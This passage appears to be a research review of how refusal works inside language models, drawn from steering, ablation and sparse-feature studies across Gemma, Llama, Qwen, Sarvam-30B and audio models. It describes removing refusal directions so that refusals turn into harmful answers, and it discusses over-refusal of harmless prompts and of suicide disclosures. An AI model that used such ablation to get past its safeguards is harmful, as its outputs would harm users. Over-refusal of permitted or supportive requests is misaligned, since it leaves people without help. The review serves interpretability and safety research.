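| Help with crimes and hate speech | 0.92 |
| Unsupported tasks and vague questions | 0.80 |
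| General safety and unsupported tasks | 0.30 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |

Directions from different samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the low values. The high values may be somewhat inflated because ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, and anything unusual about that pool would appear in all ten.

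The researchers then steered the model with each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that the model normally refuses half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At a high steering strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each kind. Most directions had similar effects in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

The stated reasons for refusing differed, however. Joad and colleagues steered with each direction on 25 harmful prompts that the model already refused, and had a language model classify the answers. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of refusals. In a separate example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady while steered with the direction for unsupported tasks, the model replied that it could not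 because it was a text-based AI without a body. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals about safety.

### One switch with several wordings

These results would make sense if the directions shared one component that makes the model refuse, and each had another component that affects the reason it gives. If $c$ is the shared direction and $s_k$ is the part specific to category $k$, at right angles to $c$, then

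$$\hat{r}_k = a_k\,c + \sqrt{1 - a_k^2}\;s_k$$

Steering with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha a_k$ along $c$. Suppose the model refuses whenever the added amount exceeds 30. At a strength of 100, directions with $a_k = 0.5$ and $a_k = 0.9$ add 50 and 90, so both cause a refusal. At a strength of 40, they add 20 and 36, so only the second does. Joad and colleagues found a similar difference at a moderate strength of $\alpha = 60$. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 66% of the harmless prompts, while the direction for hate speech made it refuse all of them.

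However, steering cannot establish that there is only one switch. If the model had eleven separate switches, each sufficient for a refusal, steering with any of them would also push the refusal rate towards 100%, where differences between the directions could not show up in the rate. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in Qwen. It left refusal rates about where they had started, at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones.

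Ablation should distinguish these possibilities better, because removing a shared switch should prevent refusals of every kind. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction computed only from WildGuard's safety prompts. In Gemma, this stopped 95.7% of refusals in the safety and policy categories, but only 25.0% of refusals of incomplete, vague, unsupported or personal requests. In Qwen, the figures were 92.4% and 75.7%. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to share much of their mechanism in Qwen, but much less in Gemma.

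Even this comparison is unreliable, because a second direction computed from WildGuard prompts stopped only 1.8% of all refusals in Gemma, while the first stopped 75.8%. Since two samples from one dataset can give such different results, it is weak evidence of different mechanisms when a direction from one category doesn't stop refusals in another.

As further evidence of a shared core, Joad and colleagues report that a direction mixing all 11 categories stopped 81.1% of refusals in Gemma. But according to their appendix, that figure comes from the best of five samples under a different selection rule. The plain mixture averaged 45.8%, which is less than the first WildGuard direction achieved without mixing.

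Their last argument for a shared core comes from sparse features. For each category, they ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. At layer 20, 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. But only about 91 of this autoencoder's features are active on an average token, so many of the 1,000 may hardly distinguish the two groups of prompts. If many features tie at or near zero, the same ones could fill the rest of every list.

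Steering with a much smaller set of features gives better evidence. Using only the top ten features of a category made Gemma refuse between 71% and 100% of the harmful prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. Some of the features recur across categories, and their labels change with the prompts used to label them. One feature was labeled as being about harmful public messages in one setting and unsupported media in another. A feature that encodes the decision to refuse would get different labels like these because it would be active in both settings, but unreliable labeling would produce the same pattern.

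### Comparing refusals with harm held fixed

Another of Joad and colleagues' comparisons bears more directly on whether there is a shared decision. They sorted prompts by both harmfulness and outcome, which makes it possible to compare refused with answered prompts separately within each group:

$$v_{\text{harmful}} = \mu_{\text{refused harmful}} - \mu_{\text{answered harmful}}, \qquad v_{\text{harmless}} = \mu_{\text{refused harmless}} - \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}$$

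Each difference is between prompts that have the same harm label but different outcomes. If Gemma used one decision for both, the two directions should be similar, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.28. Unrelated directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the two probably share something, but most of each direction is different.

The usual refusal direction, computed by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, was even less similar to $v_{\text{harmless}}$, at about 0.10. It therefore explains little about why the model refuses some harmless prompts and answers others. This is consistent with the usual direction mostly representing harm.

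Noise does not explain the low similarity, since repeated estimates of $v_{\text{harmless}}$ had a similarity of 0.77 with each other. But the prompts may differ in other ways. The harmful requests the model answers are probably milder than those it refuses, and the harmless requests it refuses may contain more alarming words than those it answers. These differences would lower the similarity even if the same decision process produced the refusals in both groups. A shared decision could also be a small part of each direction but have a large effect on the output.

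Joad and colleagues also tested whether the category directions reflect reasons for refusing rather than topics. They rewrote the 32 prompts behind a direction to keep their topics but invite a different kind of refusal, then steered Gemma with the new direction on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts to ask for things the model cannot do, refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26. Three other rewrites added only 4 to 7 refusals of the intended kind, and two produced no increase. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only the first result clearly supports this.

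### Harmful requests and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for separate refusal mechanisms by ablating sparse features. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. For each category, they ranked features in Gemma-2-9B using 10 prompts from that category and 10 ordinary questions, then ablated the top 250 at layer 20 and tested the model on new prompts.

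| Ablated features | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 250 features for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| 250 features for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Ablating each set of features strongly affected refusals in its own category and hardly affected those in the other, while ablating random features had no effect. These results don't rule out a single decision at layer 20, because two separate recognition steps that feed one decision would produce exactly the same table. Removing the features that recognise harmful requests would leave the other route into the decision intact.

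The refusal rates also overstate how much the model's behaviour changed. Khindkar and Povarova scored refusals with a phrase-based classifier, then had a language model judge 20 answers in each category. Before the ablation, the judge classified 65% of the answers to questions about the model as formal refusals and 35% as deflections, which change the subject or framing without explicitly refusing. After the ablation, 40% were formal refusals and 50% were deflections. So 90% of the answers still avoided the question, although the phrase-based classifier counted only 35% as refusals.

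The judge found a larger change in behaviour for harmful requests, classifying 25% of the answers after the ablation as neither refusals nor deflections, up from none. The features for harmful requests therefore affected whether the model refused, while those for questions about the model mostly affected how it refused.

The judge also rated compliance from 0 to 5. At layer 20, ablating the first set of features raised the average rating for harmful requests by 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.50. Ablating the second set raised the average rating for questions about the model by only 0.20, with an interval that included zero. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the first set supports refusal of harmful requests, but little evidence that the second set supports refusal of questions about the model.

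### Two circuits or a shared final stage

Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablation at two other layers of the 42-layer model, choosing features separately at each layer. The table shows how much average compliance rose in the category each feature set came from.

| Layer | Features for harmful requests | Features for questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
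| 31 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

At layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests also raised compliance on questions about the model by 0.65, compared with only 0.05 at layer 20.

They considered whether Gemma has two circuits that produce refusals independently, or two early classifiers that feed one shared mechanism for refusing. They favour two circuits because the effects of the two sets of features change differently across layers.

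That inference is weak, because the layer profiles would also differ if the two classifiers finished at different depths. Suppose the model recognises questions about itself by layer 8 and harmful requests by layer 15, and a shared decision at layer 25 depends on both results. Ablation at layer 9 could affect only questions about itself. At layer 20, ablating each set of features would affect its own category. At layer 31, the features that distinguish harmful requests from ordinary questions would include the shared decision, so ablating them would affect both categories. This matches the results for the harmful-request features.

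The spillover therefore supports a shared final stage at least as well as it supports two circuits. If that stage were fully shared, however, ablating the layer-31 features for questions about the model should also reduce refusals of harmful requests, and Khindkar and Povarova highlight spillover in only one direction. But those features had little effect on compliance even in their own category, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a smaller effect on harmful requests.

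The researchers found that the top features for harmful requests mostly concerned procedures and instructions at layer 9, but apologies, regret and warnings at layer 31. The late features may contribute wording that both kinds of refusal use, so a final stage shared by both need not be a decision.

These results all come from small samples. The interval for the spillover runs from 0.05 to 1.35, and with 20 prompts an average rise of 0.65 is only 13 points in total. Three or four answers changing from refusal to nearly full compliance would be enough to produce that. The experiment tested only three layers, so it can't show where either effect begins or whether they meet.

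A better test would take an activation pattern from layer 31 while the model refuses a harmful request and patch it into runs where the model answers a question about itself. If the pattern encodes a decision shared across refusals, the model should refuse those questions without having to describe them as harmful.

### Changing the words while the model still refuses

In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova kept the outcome nearly fixed and tried to change only the refusal's wording. They computed a difference of means between harmful requests and ordinary questions, then added it at layer 20 on the last token of each of ten questions about the model. They counted words and phrases associated with content safety, such as "dangerous" and "illegal".

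| Strength of the added direction | Safety words per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 |
| 1.0 | 7.11 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 |
| 2.0 | 10.37 |

Random directions of the same size gave values between 1.13 and 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 80%, and the answers remained coherent. Without steering, Gemma's stated reason for refusing was that its system prompt was confidential. At the highest strength, the stated reason was that sharing information about the prompt would be irresponsible and harmful.

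The result does not depend on one unusual answer. At the highest steering strength, every answer contained safety words, whereas half of the unsteered answers contained none. But the list of safety words includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of danger.

A pure decision feature should not have this effect, because the model was already going to refuse. The direction must carry information about the reason for refusing or the words to use. It could still represent harm, which could also explain the reasons Gemma 7B gave when Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction.

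The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens, while adding a random direction gave a rate of 0.22. Khindkar and Povarova describe the difference as roughly tenfold, but the increases in the two experiments are 7.82 and 2.54, a ratio of about three. The two word lists also differ in length and the phrases differ in base rate, so the comparison does not reliably show that one direction carries more information about wording than the other.

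The main result also appeared in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where the rate of safety words rose from 1.72 to 6.37. Stronger steering usually made that model incoherent. No comparable test exists for another model family.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Knowledge gives a cleaner contrast with harm, because a model can decline a question that would be perfectly safe to answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One set could look like this:

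| Type of prompt | Whose phone number the user wants |
|---|---|
| Refused for lack of knowledge | A character in a novel |
| Matched prompt that the model answers | The Library of Congress |
| Refused for safety | A resident of the user's building |
| Matched prompt that the model answers | The building's management office |

They used chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets of four prompts where all six models refused the two they should refuse and answered the other two.

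For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on the answered prompts from the average on the refused ones. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. This is much higher than most of the similarities Joad and colleagues found between safety and other categories, perhaps because using matched prompts cancels more differences in topic and form.

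Son and colleagues describe the shared component as dominant because each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto their common direction, which lies halfway between them. But this is only another way to state their similarity. If the cosine between two unit vectors is $\cos\theta$, the projection of each onto the halfway direction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}}$$

A cosine of 0.75 gives a projection of 0.94. Even two directions at right angles would give 0.71, so a large projection does not by itself show a large shared component.

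How the researchers wrote the answered prompts may also have made the directions more alike. For both kinds of refusal, they often replaced an individual with a public institution or official contact, so both directions could include the difference between asking about a person and asking about an office. Their check for shared templates does not rule this out, because it compares how similar the refused prompts are with how similar the answered prompts are. It does not measure what changes between refused and answered prompts.

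Son and colleagues next trained classifiers to separate refused from answered prompts of one kind and tested them on the other kind. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, while those trained on knowledge refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. They infer that safety refusals depend more on a shared signal. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals could also have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which would help little on safety prompts.

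Accuracy also depends on the classifier's threshold. If every safety prompt scored higher than the knowledge prompts, the classifier might label almost all the safety prompts as refusals and be right only half of the time, even if it scored every refused safety prompt above every answered one. Comparing rankings would show whether the directions differ or only the thresholds.

The safety classifier was only 82% to 86% accurate on its own kind of prompt, even though the models refused all of one group and answered all of the other. If a signal at this layer fully determined the outcome, the classifier should separate the groups almost perfectly, unless it was too poor to find that signal. The classifiers come from the layer where the two directions were most similar, a quarter to halfway through the network, so the decision may not yet be fixed there.

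Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. Their evidence for this order is a direction specific to knowledge refusals, taken from the final layer. The two kinds of refusal separate along this direction only near the end of the model. But activations usually grow with depth, and the measurement does not correct for this, so the separation could appear late just because later vectors are longer. The asymmetry between the classifiers was also present from early layers, so those layers must already contain some information about the kind of refusal.

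The reason is also unlikely to come only after the decision, because a model has to represent that a character is fictional, or that a number is private, before either fact can lead it to refuse. The late difference more likely concerns how the model expresses the reason. In one example, adding the part of a direction specific to each kind of refusal changed whether the model talked about uncertainty or safety.

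The causal evidence for a shared mechanism comes from steering, which generally increased refusals of both kinds of matched prompt. The effect was strongest in Llama and weakest in Gemma. The researchers counted refusals with a phrase list, so some of the increase could be a change in wording. They did not ablate the shared direction to check whether both kinds of refusal disappeared, which is the most important test of a claim about one shared commitment.

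### Responses to disclosures of suicidal thoughts

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, used ablation to test a refusal direction on posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These people are usually expressing distress, not asking for dangerous instructions, and a refusal can leave them without support.

The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any about suicide and self-harm. The direction still predicted which disclosures two models would refuse. Its score, where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance, was 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B. They then ablated the direction while each model responded to a set of Reddit posts that included every post that model had originally refused.

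| Model and ablation | Any refusal | Explicit refusal | Names suicide or self-harm risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, none | 35.3% | 19.7% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-mini, refusal direction | 18.6% | 0.5% | 38.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, random direction | 31.4% | 17.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 34.0% | 18.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal direction | 0.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random direction | 30.9% | 15.2% | 74.5% |

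"Any refusal" also includes answers that only refer the person elsewhere or don't engage with what they wrote. Ablation removed nearly all of these in Llama but left many in Phi-4-mini, so the direction seems to control explicit refusals more completely than other ways of not engaging.

Removing a direction derived from one kind of refusal prevented another kind, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism than a similarity between directions would be. But both kinds of message involve danger, so the direction could represent danger in general, and the models might refuse the disclosures because they treat disclosures like harmful requests.

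The last column is compatible with that explanation, since the models also mentioned the risk less often after ablation. Ablation may have weakened their internal representation of the danger, or it may only have stopped them from writing refusals that happened to mention it. Asking the models directly whether the person is at risk would distinguish these possibilities better than reading their replies.

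The answers also did not become safer as refusals fell. A separate judge checked them for problems such as inattention to the disclosure and inaccurate information. On the Reddit posts, the share of answers with at least one problem rose from 44.7% to 71.4% in Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% in Llama.

Goel and colleagues also gave the models instructions, developed with clinicians, on how to respond supportively. With these instructions, Phi-4-mini's refusals of the Reddit posts fell from 35.3% to 1.7%, and the refusal direction became weaker. Weakening the direction by the same amount without the instructions reduced refusals to 15.2%, and adding that amount back with the instructions raised them to 10.5%. Random changes of the same size did not have these effects.

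When instructed to acknowledge the disclosure and check the person's safety, Phi-4-mini named the risk in nearly all its answers, both before and after the researchers strengthened the refusal direction. The direction could therefore change refusal without changing whether the model acknowledged the danger. This is closer to what we would expect if the direction encoded the decision to refuse. However, because of the instructions, the answers may not reflect the model's own judgement of the danger.

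Llama did not show the same pattern. Subtracting the decrease reduced refusals, but random changes reduced them about as much, and adding it back did not restore refusal. The instructions probably also changed something outside the measured direction. Only the Phi-4-mini results are therefore evidence that this shared direction can vary refusal separately from recognition of danger.

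## Harm detected in middle layers and refusal written in late layers

Multilingual models offer another way to vary the outcome while holding harm fixed, because a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Hindi. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used this gap to look for the source of refusals in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. It has 30 billion parameters but only 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out its reasoning before answering.

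Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by token position. Kompella and Mahajan argue that Sarvam-30B also separates the two by layer, detecting harm in its middle layers and writing the refusal in its late layers, along a different direction.

### Two directions at different depths

The researchers used 100 malicious prompts, each with a closely matched benign twin, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. From these they computed two directions at each layer:

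- The harm direction is the difference of means between malicious and benign prompts, measured while the model reads the prompt.
- The refusal direction is the difference of means between runs where the model refused and runs where it complied, measured at the position where the model gives its verdict.

At layer 11, the harm direction is almost the same in every language. Its cosine similarity averages 0.95 between pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The activations at this layer also contain relatively little information about the prompt's language. A classifier identified the language 99.6% of the time at layer 1 and 96% at layer 18, but only 40% at layer 11. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

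Kompella and Mahajan conclude that a failure to detect harm is not why the model complies with malicious prompts in Indian languages. Weaker detection may still account for part of the gap with English, because the difference between malicious and benign prompts has a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages.

They then tested whether the harm direction separates refused from answered requests. If $a$ is how strongly the direction is present and $s$ is the typical spread within a group, the separation is

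$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{a}_{\text{complied}}}{s}$$

This value peaked at 0.95 in layer 9. If the harm values in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen refusal would have a higher harm value than a randomly chosen compliance about 75% of the time. The harm signal is related to the outcome but is far from determining it.

The difference between the average activations for refusal and compliance grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. This difference was nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. For individual languages at layer 11, the similarity ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil.

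Neither result shows that the model decides late or that refusal is independent of harm. Layer 18 has activations with unusually large norms, which would enlarge any difference measured there, and directions at right angles can still affect each other. The two directions also come from different positions, one in the prompt and the other after the model has written its reasoning.

### What the last layers contribute

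To find which parts of Sarvam-30B write the refusal, Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each layer contributes to the logit of a refusal token. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. 128 small networks called experts replace the single MLP in every layer but the first, and each token passes through only a few of them.

A gradient-based estimate put nearly all of the net effect in layer 18, the last layer. The experts there contributed +9.5 to refusal and attention contributed −8.9, so attention seems to counteract the experts' effect.

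An intervention supports the view that attention opposes refusal. Halving the output of attention in layer 18 made the model refuse 54% of the malicious prompts it had previously answered, but only 1 of 35 benign prompts. Perplexity rose by just 9%, so general damage is unlikely to explain the refusals. The evidence that the experts promote refusal is weaker. Doubling their output in layer 18 stopped the model from complying in three cases, but only six were tested and the answers were degraded.

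As in the emotion experiments, large effects in the last layer could appear even if an earlier layer had settled the outcome. In Sarvam-30B, the logit lens shows words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9, even when the request is in an Indian language, so some of the content of a refusal is present halfway through the network. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* likewise describes refusal building up gradually across layers when Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B write open-ended answers.

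The late layers may help explain why the model refuses less often in Indian languages. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English are also in the top ten for each Indian language, but at layer 18, at most two are. If the model uses different experts in each language to turn detected harm into a refusal, the experts for English could work well while those for Hindi work poorly. The evidence is only a correlation between expert use and harmful prompts, and Kompella and Mahajan present this as a candidate explanation.

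### Steering that restores refusal

The researchers next took malicious Indian-language prompts that the model had answered, and added the harm direction to the latest token at every step as the model wrote its response. They repeated this in different layers, always at the same strength.

| Layer where they added the harm direction | Prompts the model then refused |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
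| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

This resembles the layer sweep in the toy model, where changing the harm signal affected refusal only up to the layer that read it. The drop after layer 10 suggests that the model does much of its computation with the harm signal around layers 11 and 12. Kompella and Mahajan take this as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying in those layers.

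The location is less certain than the table suggests. The same added vector is probably a smaller fraction of the activation in later layers, which could explain some of the decline. The samples also seem to be small, since all five percentages are consistent with about 15 prompts per layer. In a separate experiment with the same strength at layer 10, the model refused 65% of prompts rather than 80%.

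The refusal direction, by contrast, separated refusals from compliance well, but steering with it made the model refuse in at most one of five cases.

One would expect this from a direction that encodes an effect of refusing. The model has usually written out its reasoning before it gives its verdict, and its activations reflect that text. A direction measured at the verdict can capture the words "harmful" and "cannot" in the reasoning, the tone of the answer or the opening that comes next. All of these distinguish refusals from compliance almost perfectly. Adding such a direction to a run heading towards compliance reproduces some of the signs of a refusal without its cause, much as adding to the by-product $s$ did nothing in the toy model.

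But several other explanations would give the same result:

- **Chance.** If steering worked half of the time, it would still succeed in no more than one of five cases about 19% of the time.
- **Strength.** The natural difference at layer 18 is 81.7, about twenty times the strength of 4 that worked for the harm direction. A late direction might need a much larger push.
- **A missing partner.** Refusal might need a second signal as well, as in an AND gate. Removing the direction from runs that end in refusal would test this.
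- **Opposition.** Attention in layer 18 could cancel the added signal before it reaches the output.

The direction that failed also came from one particular position. Arditi and colleagues took theirs from the template tokens before the answer, and adding it caused refusals in many models. The Sarvam result shows why a direction measured while the model is refusing needs a causal test, but it doesn't suggest that every refusal direction is a downstream effect.

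### A refusal that builds up over many tokens

In most experiments so far, researchers have looked for the decision at the end of the prompt. Kompella and Mahajan argue that in Sarvam-30B the decision forms as the model writes its response. They first added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single forward pass and used the logit lens to track the log-probability of a refusal token through the remaining layers.

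| | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| Harm direction added | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
| Change | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

The refusal token became more likely at first, but the effect had mostly faded by layer 14 and was gone at the output. When the researchers instead added the harm direction at every new token, the model refused 65% of the malicious prompts it had answered before. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. With the harm direction added, the model refused only 4% of benign prompts, so the direction seems to work mainly when the request already gives the model some reason to refuse.

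The contrast between adding the direction once and adding it repeatedly is not clear-cut, because the single addition was scored by the probability of one token and the repeated addition by the outcome of the whole response. A log-probability of −38 means a refusal word was practically impossible at that point, with or without steering. A reasoning model would normally continue its reasoning there instead of refusing. A fairer comparison would add the direction once, let the model finish, and judge the complete answer.

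Even so, refusal could easily depend on repetition. Suppose the model writes ten sentences of reasoning, steering gives each one a 10% chance of turning the reasoning towards refusal, and the model never turns back. Steering only the first sentence would then cause a refusal 10% of the time. Steering all ten would cause one

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

of the time. In this example no single moment is the decision in every run. The model might turn towards refusal in the second sentence on one prompt and in the ninth on another, and the written text would carry the result forward.

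This complicates the working definition of a refusal decision as an internal state. Later tokens can depend on a written sentence such as "this request is harmful" even if the activation that produced it has disappeared. A researcher who examines only activations could miss part of what determines the outcome.

Experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another reasoning model, suggest that the written reasoning has this role. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the model away from refusal. Fewer than half of the refusals changed when they kept its original reasoning, but nearly all changed when the model could write new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning still had about half of this effect when they reused it without steering, so activations and text both contributed.

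A model that seems about to refuse may also end up complying. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it to every token of several models' reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small group of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers. Suppressing these heads reduced harmful answers. The heads resemble the attention in Sarvam-30B's last layer, which also works against refusal.

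However, the probe may partly measure harm, because it was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers from general conversations. The high score could therefore mean that the models detected harm throughout their reasoning without ever deciding to refuse, rather than that they decided to refuse and later reversed the decision.

There is also some evidence that refusal forms late in a model that answers without writing out its reasoning. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B 20 unsafe medical requests. It refused 14 and answered 6. They used a second model to translate Gemma's activations at layer 41 into short texts, and a third to classify those texts.

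While Gemma was reading the requests, the translations expressed a safety concern for 11 of the 14 it later refused and for none of 20 harmless requests. The concern also appeared for the harmful requests it went on to answer. Explicit refusal appeared at this stage for only 5 of the 14 refused requests. Once Gemma had begun its response, explicit refusal appeared for all 14 and for none of the 6 harmful requests it answered.

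These results fit a model that detects harm first and decides to refuse only as it starts its response. But activations during an apology would reflect refusal even if the model had decided earlier. Hauke and colleagues examined only one of 62 layers, so the decision could have been present in another layer while Gemma was processing the prompt. The translations may also include content that is likely under the translating model but absent from Gemma's activations.

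The claim that refusal builds up over many tokens rests on Sarvam-30B alone. Kompella and Mahajan repeated some of their tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where they also found late experts that support refusal and attention that opposes it. But they ran Qwen without reasoning, so they could not test what happens as the reasoning unfolds. Their refusal labels also come largely from a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which agreed with phrase matching on 38 of 39 answers. They did not have people check the labels on a large scale.

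### A direction for the word "as"

The late direction in Qwen3-1.7B that promotes variants of "as" is a more specific example of a signal close to the output. The model's stock refusal begins "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the direction looked like a signal for that opening. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei tested whether the direction also controls the rest of the answer.

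He chose 30 questions about recent events to which the model had given a wrong answer instead of "I don't know." He added the direction once, after the last layer, at the final token of the prompt. The strength in the table is a fraction of the activation's length.

| Strength | Answers that open like a refusal | Answers that a judge classifies as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
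| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

The direction almost completely controlled how the answers opened, but most of them did not refuse. In one case, the model began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director for a film. Scoring only the first word would have given a success rate of 100%, more than three times the rate at which the model declined to answer.

Kazei then left the activations unchanged and forced the model to begin its answers with "As". The judge classified 37% of these answers as refusals. With 30 questions, the difference between 30% and 37% is only two answers, so the direction may have no effect beyond choosing the first word. Forcing the model to begin with "No" produced 27% refusals.

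This test holds the opening fixed, as the definition of a refusal decision requires. When the response began with "As", the model completed a refusal on all 30 questions it had originally refused, but on only about a third of the questions it had answered wrongly, where the "As" was forced. The groups must therefore differ in something besides the opening. That difference could be a decision to refuse, or information about the question that makes one continuation more likely than another.

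The wording signal comes late in a single forward pass, but it affects the rest of the answer. When Kazei subtracted the direction on questions the model normally refused, even a strength of 0.3 cut refusals from 100% to 40%. In most of the cases where the model no longer refused, it made up an answer. Choosing a different first word was often enough to prevent a refusal.

Random directions had much weaker effects. At strengths of 0.3 and 0.9, they produced refusals on at most 13% of the questions the model had answered wrongly. Kazei also found a sparse feature for the word "as" and, by searching directly for a vector that produces refusal openings, a third direction. Both changed nearly all the openings at a lower strength than the original direction, but neither raised the refusal rate above 30%. Finding a direction that controls the first word more efficiently therefore did not help Kazei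 locate the decision.

The activity of an apology feature from the same autoencoder can reveal little about its role. The feature was active on 97% of the refusals, although the model did not open them with an apology. Adding it strongly made none of 60 answers begin with "Sorry" or "Oops", but it made some begin with "There", another common opening of the model's refusals.

The same method gave a somewhat different result in Gemma 2 2B, where Kazei intervened at layer 19, before the end of the network. Adding the model's refusal direction at strengths of about 0.3 and 0.9 made it refuse 30% and 40% of questions it had answered wrongly, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. But subtracting it at similar strengths left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place. Llama 3.2 3B refused so often that only 12 wrong answers were available, too few for a clear test.

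All of these refusals concern a lack of knowledge, and Son and colleagues found that such refusals overlap only partially with safety refusals. A safety refusal that opens with "As" or "I" could therefore depend on its first word more or less strongly than these do. Kazei did not test whether the direction in Qwen3-1.7B overlaps with the one for safety refusals.

### First-word preference in audio models

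Safety refusals in audio models show a similar gap between the opening and the answer. An audio language model connects a network that processes speech to an ordinary text model. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) investigated whether refusals of spoken requests depend more on a direction in the speech component or on one in the text model. They used 588 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on a related subject, all read aloud by a synthetic voice.

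They scored refusal by comparing two lists of possible first tokens. The list $\mathcal{R}$ contains refusal openings such as "I" and "Sorry", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains openings such as "Sure" and "Here". If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the refusal margin is

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}$$

A positive margin means the model favours a refusal opening. Foo and Lee computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer they tested and ablated it in that layer only. In Qwen2.5-Omni, whose text model has 28 layers, the average margin started at 6.85.

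| Where they ablated the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Output of the speech component | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The effect was concentrated between layers 14 and 26 and peaked at layer 17. Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any site. Restoring the ablated component at layer 16 recovered 95% of the lost margin, so this one direction accounts for most of the effect there.

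The layer 8 direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but ablating it hardly affected the margin. To check whether self-repair could explain this, Foo and Lee ablated the directions in layers 8 to 15 together, and the margin fell by 6.01. But layer 15 has a large effect of its own, so this drop doesn't show that other layers compensate when an earlier layer's direction is ablated.

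The harmless requests came from templates, while the harmful ones were phrased more naturally, so the direction could partly encode phrasing. With naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, but it was still much larger than the effect at layer 8 (−0.03).

Foo and Lee then checked whether ablation changed the full answers by counting how many of the original refusals became harmful answers, as judged by a classifier. The changes in margin for the layers in the table come from separate runs.

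| Model | Original margin | Layer | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | 16 | −7.10 | 75% |
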